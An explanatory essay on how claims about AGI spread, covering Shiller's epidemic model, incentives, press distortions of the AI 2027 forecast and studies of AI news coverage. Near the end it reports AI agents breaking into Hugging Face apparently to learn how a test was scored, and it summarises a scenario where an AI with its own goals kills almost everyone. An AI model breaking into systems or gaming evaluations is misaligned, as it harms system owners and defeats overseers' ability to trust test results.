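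These two reactions differ more than they seem to, because a forecaster who moves a prediction of AGI from 2027 to 2030 after a weak model release has changed a belief in response to evidence, and the group in Arizona had not. One can fairly ask whether the forecaster moved the date far enough, but one can also ask whether sceptics have changed their views enough. David Krueger, an AI researcher who expects AGI in perhaps five years, told Heaven that the belief that AGI would not come was the real article of faith.

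Heaven qualifies the comparison, saying that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy theory and that the field's results are often impressive. Heaven also complained that believers talked as if they knew something outsiders did not, but that nobody could ever say what it was. METR's assessment has since weakened this part of the comparison by showing that Anthropic's staff did know something outsiders did not. This does not prove that AGI is near, but it does mean that some of the insiders' confidence came from data, which is unusual for a conspiracy theory.

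### Stories that spread like diseases

The economist Robert Shiller offers an explanation that does not depend on anyone's motives. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, borrows a model that Kermack and McKendrick devised in 1927 for epidemics. It divides people into those who have not caught the story (S, for susceptible), those who are telling it (I, for infected) and those who have lost interest (R, for recovered). If each letter stands for a share of the population, so that S + I + R = 1, the shares change over time as follows:

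dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

The retelling rate, c, measures how readily tellers turn listeners into new tellers, and r measures how quickly tellers stop telling the story. The second equation shows that the number of tellers grows only while cS is greater than r. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the story spreads only if c is greater than r.

Take a million people, one of whom starts telling a story, and let r be 0.14 a day, so that an average teller keeps going for about seven days. Lecture slides from Princeton University (2020) use this value of r with c = 0.28. Lower values of c show how sharp the threshold is:

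| Retelling rate c | New tellers per teller at the start (c/r) | People who ever tell the story |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.93 | 14 |
| 0.15 | 1.07 | About 130,000 |
| 0.28 | 2.00 | About 797,000 |

In the first row, each teller produces an average of 0.93 new tellers, so the total is 1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + …, or about 14. In the other two rows, the story spreads widely, and the share of people who ever tell it, x, solves x = 1 − e^(−cx/r). Raising the retelling rate by 15%, from 0.13 to 0.15, therefore increases the number of people who ever tell the story from 14 to about 130,000. Even then, the number of tellers would double only every 69 days, and about 40 people would be telling the story after a year. Shiller similarly points out that by the time the public notices a real story, its trigger may be far in the past and hard to find.

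The model predicts that interest in a story will rise, peak and fall even if the facts stay the same. Shiller's example is the Laffer curve, a diagram used to argue that cutting taxes can raise revenue. Newspaper mentions of the curve climbed steeply after 1977, peaked in 1981 and then declined for years. On this view, an idea's lasting influence reflects the ratio of the contagion rate (c) to the recovery rate (r) in its first epidemic, so it is not evidence that the idea is correct.

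Stories also lose their novelty, which lowers c, but a new name can restore that novelty. Hanna and Bender suggest that "AGI" now evokes the awesome power that "AI" did before marketers overused the term. MIT Technology Review observed that by late 2025 technology executives had begun to talk about superintelligence instead of AGI.

Nobody can measure the contagion rate c before a story spreads, though, so the model can be fitted afterwards to almost any rise and fall. Shiller treats it as a metaphor for a family of models, and Cato Institute's *Narrative Economics*, a review of the book Shiller later wrote, acknowledges that we do not know why a given story goes viral. The equations also assume that people meet at random, whereas the head of a large company can reach millions in an afternoon. Shiller replies that mass media may simply raise c. That keeps the equations usable but doesn't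 explain why c rose, since a good advertising campaign and a startling new AI model could both raise it.

### Who gains from the claim

Shiller also notes that interested parties shape stories to make them spread, and plenty of people gain from the claim that AGI is near. Companies and their shareholders gain money, and the companies also gain staff. An unnamed senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always had to be six months to a year away. If it were further off, the executive said, the company could not recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm known for high pay, and if it were closer, there would be little point. This is almost the reverse of deep hype, because the predicted date must always be near and so keeps arriving.

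The claim can bring influence and lighter regulation too. Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy, told the magazine that people compare the race to AGI with the race to the atomic bomb, in which whoever finishes first gains power over everyone else. A government that believes this will hesitate to slow its own companies. Since nobody has agreed on what counts as AGI, companies can also say they are close to it for as long as investors believe them. Tina Law, another policy researcher, said that when people think a technology is inevitable, they begin to doubt whether they can resist it.

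Critics extend this argument to warnings about human extinction, arguing that a warning that a product might end humanity also advertises its power. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that such warnings distract from present problems and justify leaving control of AGI to a few companies that present themselves as responsible. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry's development.

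Many of the people who warn about AGI have no stake in the industry and want things that would ruin it, so their warnings are hard to explain as marketing. Krueger wants companies to stop building such systems immediately. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a non-profit research institute, want an international ban, which they would enforce even at the risk of nuclear retaliation. These people do have smaller stakes, including book sales, donations and reputations, but they would keep most of those if they called for something milder.

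Sincere warnings can still help the industry. MIT Technology Review credits Yudkowsky with introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who then became one of the company's first large investors. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. AI Now Institute's charge is about effects like these, so it holds even if the warnings are sincere. The stronger charge, that extinction warnings are a sales technique, may be true of some executives but is not true of people who want the industry to stop selling AI.

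### AI kept improving

It is hard to explain by self-interest alone why claims about AGI spread when they did. When Legg and Hassabis helped to found DeepMind in 2010, they stood to gain if people believed in AGI, yet Legg recalls "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". By 2020, Legg told MIT Technology Review, the idea was "coming in from the cold". AI had become much better over that decade, while the founders' interest in being believed had stayed the same.

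According to the evidence explanation, people see a machine do something they thought only a person could do, and conclude that machines may eventually do the rest. The release of GPT-4 in 2023 is an example. Microsoft researchers who had tried an early version published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", and Ben Goertzel remembers that AGI "genuinely started to seem more plausible" to researchers at that point. His recollection is useful because he does not believe that language models will become AGI, so he was not defending his own view.

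Better AI does not by itself show that AGI is close, and someone with good reason to be impressed by it can still misjudge the date by 20 years. This explanation is also hard to separate from the first one, because talk of AGI and AI's abilities could be expected to rise together under either. AI improved partly because companies spent enormous sums on computing power, and they raised some of that money by promising AGI. Such promises can therefore help produce the progress that is later taken as evidence for them.

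To tell the five apart, one would need periods in which ability and interest moved in different directions. Two imaginary cases show what to look for:

| Explanation | AI stops improving, but companies still need money | AI keeps improving, but companies gain nothing from AGI talk |
|---|---|---|
| Promises and obligations | New promises replace old ones until backers leave | Talk weakens, because nobody has to renew a promise |
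| Deep hype | Talk continues and becomes vaguer | Talk weakens |
| Epidemic | Talk fades once the story is stale | Talk fades once the story is stale |
| Interest | Talk continues | Talk fades |
| Evidence | Talk fades and dates move later | Talk continues and dates move earlier |

Both cases have happened only partly. After GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, forecast dates for AGI moved later. After a year of much stronger results, Sentinel's forecasters moved theirs earlier. These shifts support the evidence explanation, at least for people who forecast seriously. However, OpenAI's valuation rose after GPT-5, which supports hype or interest as the explanation if investors were paying for AGI.

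OpenAI's contract with Microsoft provides another partial test of the interest explanation. Until April 2026, a confirmed declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI money, yet Greg Brockman announced "the AGI era" only after that incentive had ended, when OpenAI had a far better model to show. This timing counts against a simple version of the explanation but does not rule out interest, since a product launch is a good time for a bold claim and the contract's expert panel might have rejected an earlier claim.

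A fuller test would use many more dates. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but does not compare the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds. Such a comparison would also have to include the release dates of new models, because companies find it easiest to raise money just after a success.

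## How a forecast changes as it is repeated

A claim about AGI can change as it spreads. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released the scenario *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025 through his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. It is a good case to follow because they published their probabilities, dated their revisions and listed the mistakes they found in press coverage. Eighteen months later, a news site reported that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI forecast to 2034, but he had never given that year as his median for AGI.

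### The scenario and the numbers behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AI takes over the company's programming. Research speeds up, AI takes over the research as well, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence. Meanwhile, China steals the company's model, and staff find signs that the AI has goals of its own. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending the company keeps going, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending it takes a few extra months and just manages to make its AI safe. *AI 2027* describes its story as "one of many possible futures".

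The probabilities are in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, in which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. One of their methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025 a leading model could complete tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and they estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, which takes about 16.3 doublings. At a steady pace, these would take 73 months, until April 2031.

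Lifland also gave a 45% chance that progress would speed up, and modelled this by making each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

For 16.3 doublings this gives 37 months, or April 2028. The total cannot exceed 45 months, however many doublings are needed, so on this assumption AI would reach even an infinite horizon by December 2028. That assumption alone, which Lifland thought slightly less likely than not, moves the date by three years. The full model also allowed for cost, speed and AI's help with research, and it drew every input from a wide range.

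After adjusting for what the models left out, Lifland gave a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% range from 2026 to after 2050. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, and three professional forecasters had a combined median of 2033. They all assumed no large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves.

When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. None of the medians the group has published was 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the text to make it livelier, gave two reasons for keeping that year in the title: Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and "it would be annoying to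 change". Alexander suggested reading the forecast as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a four in five chance of moving more slowly.

### From the launch to the vice president

Fortune (2025) mentioned Kokotajlo and Alexander the next day, in an article comparing when Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI expected AGI. On May 7 Lifland responded to criticism of the forecast by adding two years to the medians from both of its models. On May 15 the New York Times ran an interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In the transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), the host begins by warning that "some kind of machine god" may arrive by 2027. Kokotajlo soon interrupts his own account of the scenario to say that he now expects "more like 2028 instead of 2027", a correction missing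 from the headline.

The scenario's web page also links to audio and video versions. A year is much easier to convey in a video than a supplement full of ranges. Introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez said that over a million people had read the scenario in its first weeks, including the US vice president, JD Vance.

Vice President Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter *AI #117* (2025), took this as encouragement to write essays, since someone powerful might read them. The Guardian later wrote more cautiously that Vance "appeared to reference" the scenario, in a story that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. When the interviewer asked about a pause in AI development, Vance wondered whether China would pause too. Some of the scenario's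 readers were pleased that a vice president would discuss a pause at all, while others were dismayed that he came away from a story in which racing China leads to extinction worried about losing the race. The remark shows that *AI 2027* reached the White House, but not that it changed any policy.

### Revisions in both directions

The forecasters kept revising their dates for AGI, by which they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

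| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again | Slightly earlier again |

The press paid most attention to the delay. At the end of December 2025 the group released a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because it projected that AI would help researchers less before that point. Within days the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". eWeek's *How AI Progression May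 Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer". But the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity, as the Guardian acknowledged further down in its article.

The Guardian also reported that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034. TechCentral.ie repeated that year but changed another date. The Guardian wrote that in the scenario AI could kill everyone "by mid-2030". TechCentral.ie wrote "by the mid-2030s", which made the date about five years later.

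In its January post, the AI Futures Project listed the kinds of mistakes it had found in this coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a date from the new model, which made the delay look like seven years. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years, and Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the most likely year had moved only to about 2028 or 2029. Journalists had also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo.

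The group was partly to blame because, as it admitted, it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. Its website opened with results based on Lifland's settings. A note explained this, but most visitors knew Kokotajlo's name better. The group changed the default and wrote to the publications. The only one that replied denied that anything was wrong.

The forecast dates reversed direction in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than the forecasters had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates that were slightly earlier still.

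### The report of October 2026

On October 12, 2026, after both of these updates, Auton AI News published *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), which said that Kokotajlo had set a deadline for AGI and "Now he's moved it". According to Voss, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had gone from 2027 to 2034. The article dated this revision to January but did not include the two later ones.

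Both years in Voss's headline, 2027 and 2034, are wrong. At publication, 2027 was the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but his median was 2028. In January 2026, his median for AGI was December 2030. The year 2034 referred to superintelligence, as Voss writes a few lines below the headline. It almost certainly came from the default display on the group's website, which uses Lifland's settings.

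The display showed the result when every input took its median value, which can differ a good deal from the median of all the possible results, so the 2034 figure was not Lifland's median either. Lifland told AXRP that his median for superintelligence was probably 2036. The "2034" in the headline was therefore a nine-month-old output from a model, for a different milestone and with a different person's settings.

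Four weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that 2027 would probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AGI would arrive before 2028.

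The main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic. The authors calculated from it that AI's help alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level the 2025 scenario did not reach until five months later. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The dates had moved later in January in large part because the authors underestimated AI's help with research, so Voss was repeating the delay just before much of its basis was proved wrong.

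Some of the coverage in November was careful. The headline of 凤凰网's Chinese article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) says that a super AI researcher "may" arrive next year, which is weaker than the authors' "likely". The article named the right milestone, kept the condition that nobody deliberately slows development, and warned that METR had only guessed how much of the speed-up was due to AI. The page's short description was less accurate. It said that the forecast had moved forward by five months, mistaking the comparison with the scenario for the change in the authors' dates.

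### One forecast, four headlines

A forecast can change a lot as it is repeated, even if no one makes a mistake. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving that year, 14% in 2027, 11% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. These probabilities add up to 50%. The forecaster spreads another 40% evenly over the years from 2031 to 2045 and leaves 10% for later dates or never. The mode is 2027, the median is 2030 and the 90% point is 2045.

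| Headline | Why it is defensible | What a reader may expect |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI most likely to arrive in 2027" | No other single year has as high a chance | AGI next year |
| "Even odds of AGI by 2030" | The chances up to the end of 2030 add up to 50% | AGI in about five years |
| "Forecaster 90% sure of AGI by 2045" | Only 10% is left for later or never | AGI in about 20 years |
| "AGI will probably miss 2027" | There is a 78% chance that it will not arrive by the end of 2027 | No AGI any time soon |

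The top and bottom headlines are both true, though they seem to contradict each other. The top one compares 2027 with each other year, while the bottom one compares all the years up to 2027 with all the years after it. A journalist who takes the mode from this forecast and the median from an identical one a year later will report a three-year delay, although no probability has changed. Part of the delay reported in the January 2026 articles arose this way.

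A forecast also changes when its conditions are dropped. Suppose the invented numbers hold only if governments don't slow AI down, and the forecaster sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push AGI past 2045. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 0.7 × 50% = 35%, and the overall median moves from 2030 to about the end of 2038. A headline of "Even odds of AGI by 2030" would put that median eight years too early. Omitting the condition would be worse for the November update, because Lifland and colleagues were urging companies to pause and so wanted the condition to fail. Without it, their warning about what will happen unless people act reads like a prediction that it will happen regardless.

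Replacing one milestone with another can shift a forecast by a similar amount. In early 2026 Lifland's median was 2032 for an AI that could replace a company's programmers, 2035 for AGI and about 2036 for superintelligence. A reporter who used the three terms interchangeably could misstate his forecast by up to about four years in either direction.

Journalists are less to blame for calling the scenario a prediction, because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the story was their best guess. That makes "prediction" a fair word for the main line of the story, but not for its details. Lifland told AXRP that the team had chosen a specific goal for the AI because a concrete story needs one, though they gave it perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He also thought it less than 50% likely that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, though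 many of his co-authors had been closer to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Inc's headline, "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", presented one of the scenario's two endings as a prediction and dated it three years earlier than the scenario did.

Old figures can also circulate even when no one is careless. AXRP published its interview with Lifland in August 2026 but recorded it before the April update. Listeners therefore heard that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2030, although in April he had changed it to a date roughly 18 months sooner. Lifland did tell them where to find the latest numbers. A forecast revised every few months goes out of date faster than most articles and podcasts, and few people check the date of a number they already remember.

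These changes can make AGI seem closer or further away. The press put it nearer than most of the authors did in spring 2025, and further away in January and October 2026. The headlines all gave a single year, and those in 2026 also reported that a man had changed his mind. Such a story is easier to retell than a range from 2026 to after 2050.

### Whether to put a year in the title

Lifland and Kokotajlo defend the scenario by arguing that a concrete story makes people think about a danger they would otherwise ignore. Lifland said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that people who took up AI safety because of this one probably had a clearer idea of what might go wrong. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo added that many plans turn out to be unworkable once someone thinks through the steps needed to carry them out. Dates also make a forecast testable.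 By February 2026, they could compare the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened.

The early arrival of AGI can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. The hypothetical forecast gives a 22% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and few governments would ignore a 22% chance of war. This is a reason to publish a fast scenario, but the title *AI 2027* includes the year and leaves out the probability.

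Critics reply that a missed date damages credibility and makes the public take later warnings less seriously. Gary Marcus had already called the scenario a "work of fiction". Some readers thought it disingenuous to build the story around the most likely year when the authors' own medians were later. The coverage in January 2026 partly supports the critics. The Irish Examiner described Kokotajlo as rolling back "his timeline for AI doom" a full year before 2027 began, so he was losing credibility over the date before it had passed.

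It is unclear how much credibility Kokotajlo lost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions to the November update and found both people who had moved their own predicted dates earlier and many sceptics. These reactions don't show whether people trusted Kokotajlo less after the update. METR's findings had prompted much of the rethinking, so those who changed their minds did not need to trust him, and the sceptics may have doubted him all along.

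The scenario drew a great deal of attention but much less debate than intended. Lifland put its reception at about the 90th percentile of his expectations, but the title made people focus on the year more than the team had anticipated. The team had offered prizes for rival scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the follow-up to *AI 2027*, was published in summer 2026. It recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without that agreement. Anyone who sees only the title could easily conclude that the *AI 2027* forecast has moved back by 13 years.

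## How news organisations report AGI

In March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* came out, two New York Times journalists told general readers that AI insiders expected AGI within a few years. Private expectations like this become public stories when someone close to the technology talks to a journalist, who decides whom else to quote. An editor then adds a headline, and other outlets repeat the story. Any of these steps can make the claim sound more certain, even if every quotation is accurate.

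### Ezra Klein, Ben Buchanan and Kevin Roose

Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcast host, opened The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, released on March 4, 2025, by saying that for a couple of months "person after person" from AI companies and government had privately told him AGI would arrive within two or three years. "And I think they're right," he said. One of them was Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. Klein invited Buchanan onto the show partly because no AI company was paying him.

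Buchanan was less certain than the episode's title, which presents one former official's opinion as something the government knows. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit the systems of "the next couple of years". He then defined it as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can, and said he didn't know "that we'll quite see that in the next four years or so", though he expected something like it. When Klein spoke of systems that could replace people in demanding jobs, Buchanan added "or key parts of" those jobs. In a blog post about the episode, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)*, Marketing AI Institute told readers that Buchanan thought systems able to handle "virtually any cognitive task" might be only a few years away, which fairly summarises his first answer but leaves out his second.

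Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the same newspaper, published a column later that month that also ran in the Oman Observer, under the headline *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. The headline made a stronger claim than the column. Roose had predicted that "one or more AI companies will claim" to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that people would then argue about whether it was real. He acknowledged that AGI itself might not come until 2036, but thought governments and companies should start preparing anyway.

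Roose's job gave him unusual access. He lived in San Francisco and every week met engineers and entrepreneurs who told him that enormous changes were close. He quoted the AI executives Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, but conceded that AI executives stand to profit from hype. To meet that objection, he cited people outside the companies, including Buchanan and two of the most influential AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. As further evidence, he reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 9% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems, while its o1 model, released several months later, scored 74%.

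Klein said that his informants had come to him "independent of each other", but how much weight their agreement deserves depends on whether their evidence was independent too. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within three years, or odds of 1 to 9, and believes that insiders are twice as likely to predict it if it is coming than if it isn't. Five predictions based on separate evidence multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, giving odds of 32 to 9, a chance of 78%. If all five people base their predictions on the same unreleased model, they supply only one piece of evidence, and the odds double to 2 to 9, a chance of 18%. Klein's informants based their belief partly on what they saw "inside the places they work", so colleagues at one company probably shared much of their evidence. Buchanan's view was more useful because he had watched the trends from government, but Roose's readers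 then encountered it again in a list of independent voices.

Critics responded within days. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, put the chance of AGI in the next two to three years at "almost zero". In 2001 he had published a list of four missing abilities: applying abstract rules reliably to new cases, reasoning with abstractions, keeping track of individual things without inventing facts about them, and understanding complex sentences. Nobody had found a principled solution to any of them in the quarter-century since, so he doubted that all four would be solved in three years. Marcus also complained that the interview left out contrary evidence, such as the mixed reviews of OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5. The omission mattered because Klein and Buchanan then discussed policies, including limits on chip exports, that made most sense if AGI was near.

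Max Read, a technology journalist, objected more to the term AGI than to predictions of when it would arrive. In *The AI backlash backlash*, he accepted that AI had become more reliable and that more people were finding it useful. But he wrote that insiders had been "whispering stuff like this for years", and that AGI could mean anything from a superintelligence to a program that handles office email. A month later, in *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, he said that people imagined AGI as a monster that wakes when someone throws a switch, which distracted them from changes already under way. He also thought that journalists who adopted the industry's term were helping companies to raise money, and that they could report that AI was powerful without saying that AGI was coming.

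### Whom newspapers quote

Klein and Roose were giving their opinions, but ordinary news coverage has also relied heavily on the industry. In 2018 Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets: the Telegraph, Mail Online, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired (Brennen 2019, *Making Robots Public*). The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities (Nielsen, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*). A companion analysis found that the coverage encouraged readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a group of technologies that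 together could solve almost any problem.

News organisations continued to rely on industry sources after ChatGPT's release. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) analysed a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. Some of this is unavoidable, since a newspaper can't cover companies without quoting them. Barakat also found that some articles called people from the industry "AI experts" while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", which is harder to defend.

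Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, tested whether the tone of AI coverage varies with the choice of sources, using 208 articles published by the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it gave more weight to AI's benefits or its costs and whether the people quoted had a stake in the product discussed. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were developing the product themselves.

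| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The difference is large, but sources may not have caused all of it. Reporters choose sources to suit the story, calling a product's makers about a launch and former employees about a scandal. Journalists can also supply the criticism themselves. Among New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal. Vicsek and colleagues found that extravagant promises were rare in all three papers and mostly appeared in a sentence or two linked to someone from the industry who was developing the product.

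### How often the news mentions AGI

Very few studies measure AGI in the news. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes research on AI discourse at scale as "relatively small", and most of it concerns AI in general. The closest study, by Vicsek and colleagues, reports that "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent from its 208 articles, and that articles using the terms tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Those articles all predate ChatGPT, so they provide a baseline for later coverage but don't show how it changed.

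Studies that include later articles measured other things. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted coverage by type of risk and found that the mix varied between countries. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* searched 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024 for language that gives AI a human-like mind, and found it present but not dominant. Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that two American newspapers discussed the social and economic effects of AI most. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) is about AGI, but it studies audiences. None of this work could show whether the dates newspapers gave for AGI changed when forecasters revised theirs.

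*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is the largest comparison of tone. It covers 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, along with 4,000 articles on other subjects. Two language models summarised the moral of each story in a sentence and a few keywords. North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral. Most of that gap arose because North American news was gloomier in general, and it shrank to five points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was. In North America, 33% of articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of articles on other subjects.

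A negative story can still be credulous, so these findings don't disprove the complaint that the press is too friendly to AI companies. An article warning that AI will take every office job by 2028 may repeat a chief executive's forecast without checking it. Magalhães and Smit found something similar in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the newspapers did not simply hype AI, but they described its impact as unavoidable. Magalhães argues that this still served the interests of the big technology companies. Studies of tone don't measure credulity because they don't record whether journalists checked the claims they reported.

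### Too trusting or too dismissive

Nielsen concludes that coverage "tends to be led by industry sources" and that reporters often take their claims at face value. Read's criticism of Klein and Roose is similar. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, made nearly the opposite complaint in *The media reckons with AGI*, published in December 2024 on Nieman Lab, a Harvard website about journalism. He wrote that most journalists met the subject with "an eyeroll and a scoff", and feared they were repeating a mistake from early coverage of climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate that the danger was real and imminent, yet for decades reporters gave doubters equal standing with the scientific consensus.

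One weakness of the comparison is that there was no such consensus about AGI. Giving two sides equal space misleads readers when the evidence strongly favours one, but AI researchers' forecasts ranged over decades. Hansen also worked for a government agency, while many of the people predicting AGI worked for companies that were selling AI. Hashim had a smaller interest, as grants director at Tarbell, which pays for reporting on AI. But his argument doesn't need a consensus, because AGI's consequences are large enough to deserve coverage if it has even a modest chance of arriving soon. He also acknowledged that the insiders could be wrong.

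The two camps agree on much of what a good article about AGI should include. Suppose a company's chief executive tells a reporter that AGI is two years away, and the newspaper prints the remark with a rebuttal from a sceptical professor. Read would object that nobody said what AGI meant, and Hashim that readers learned nothing about what would happen if the executive were right. A better article would state the definition, what the executive gains if people believe the prediction, and how the executive's earlier predictions turned out. It would quote someone who had examined the company's models but owned no shares in it. It would also ask what governments had done to prepare, as Hashim wanted reporters to do when covering the police, the military and inequality. The two men would still disagree about whether to use the word AGI at all, and about how many such articles a newspaper should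 run.

### The coverage of autumn 2026

Around the start of 2026, several executives were distancing themselves from the term "AGI". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* quoted Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, calling it a form of marketing "hypnosis", and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, calling it "outdated". Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang revived the term that September by announcing that AGI had arrived, but by then much of the news about AGI was coming from other people.

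Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"), lists what drove alarmed coverage in the second week of September: a hacking attack by a "civilisation" of machines, a prophecy from an OpenAI and Anthropic "whistleblower", and estimates of the chance of human extinction. The attack was probably the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how a test was scored. "Civilisation" was a dramatic word for this, but the break-in was a real event rather than an executive's prediction.

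Many media critics faulted this coverage. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote on September 24 that the AI industry had persuaded reporters to repeat "doomsday gibberish" with little connection to reality. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption hides the effects of data centres and military AI. The media scholar Jeff Jarvis complained that the press treats the heads of AI companies as intellectuals. Downes (2026), in *They’re Covering the Wrong AI Story*, called his argument overstated but added that "it's not wrong". Linehan (2026) was milder, complaining in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left people short of answers.

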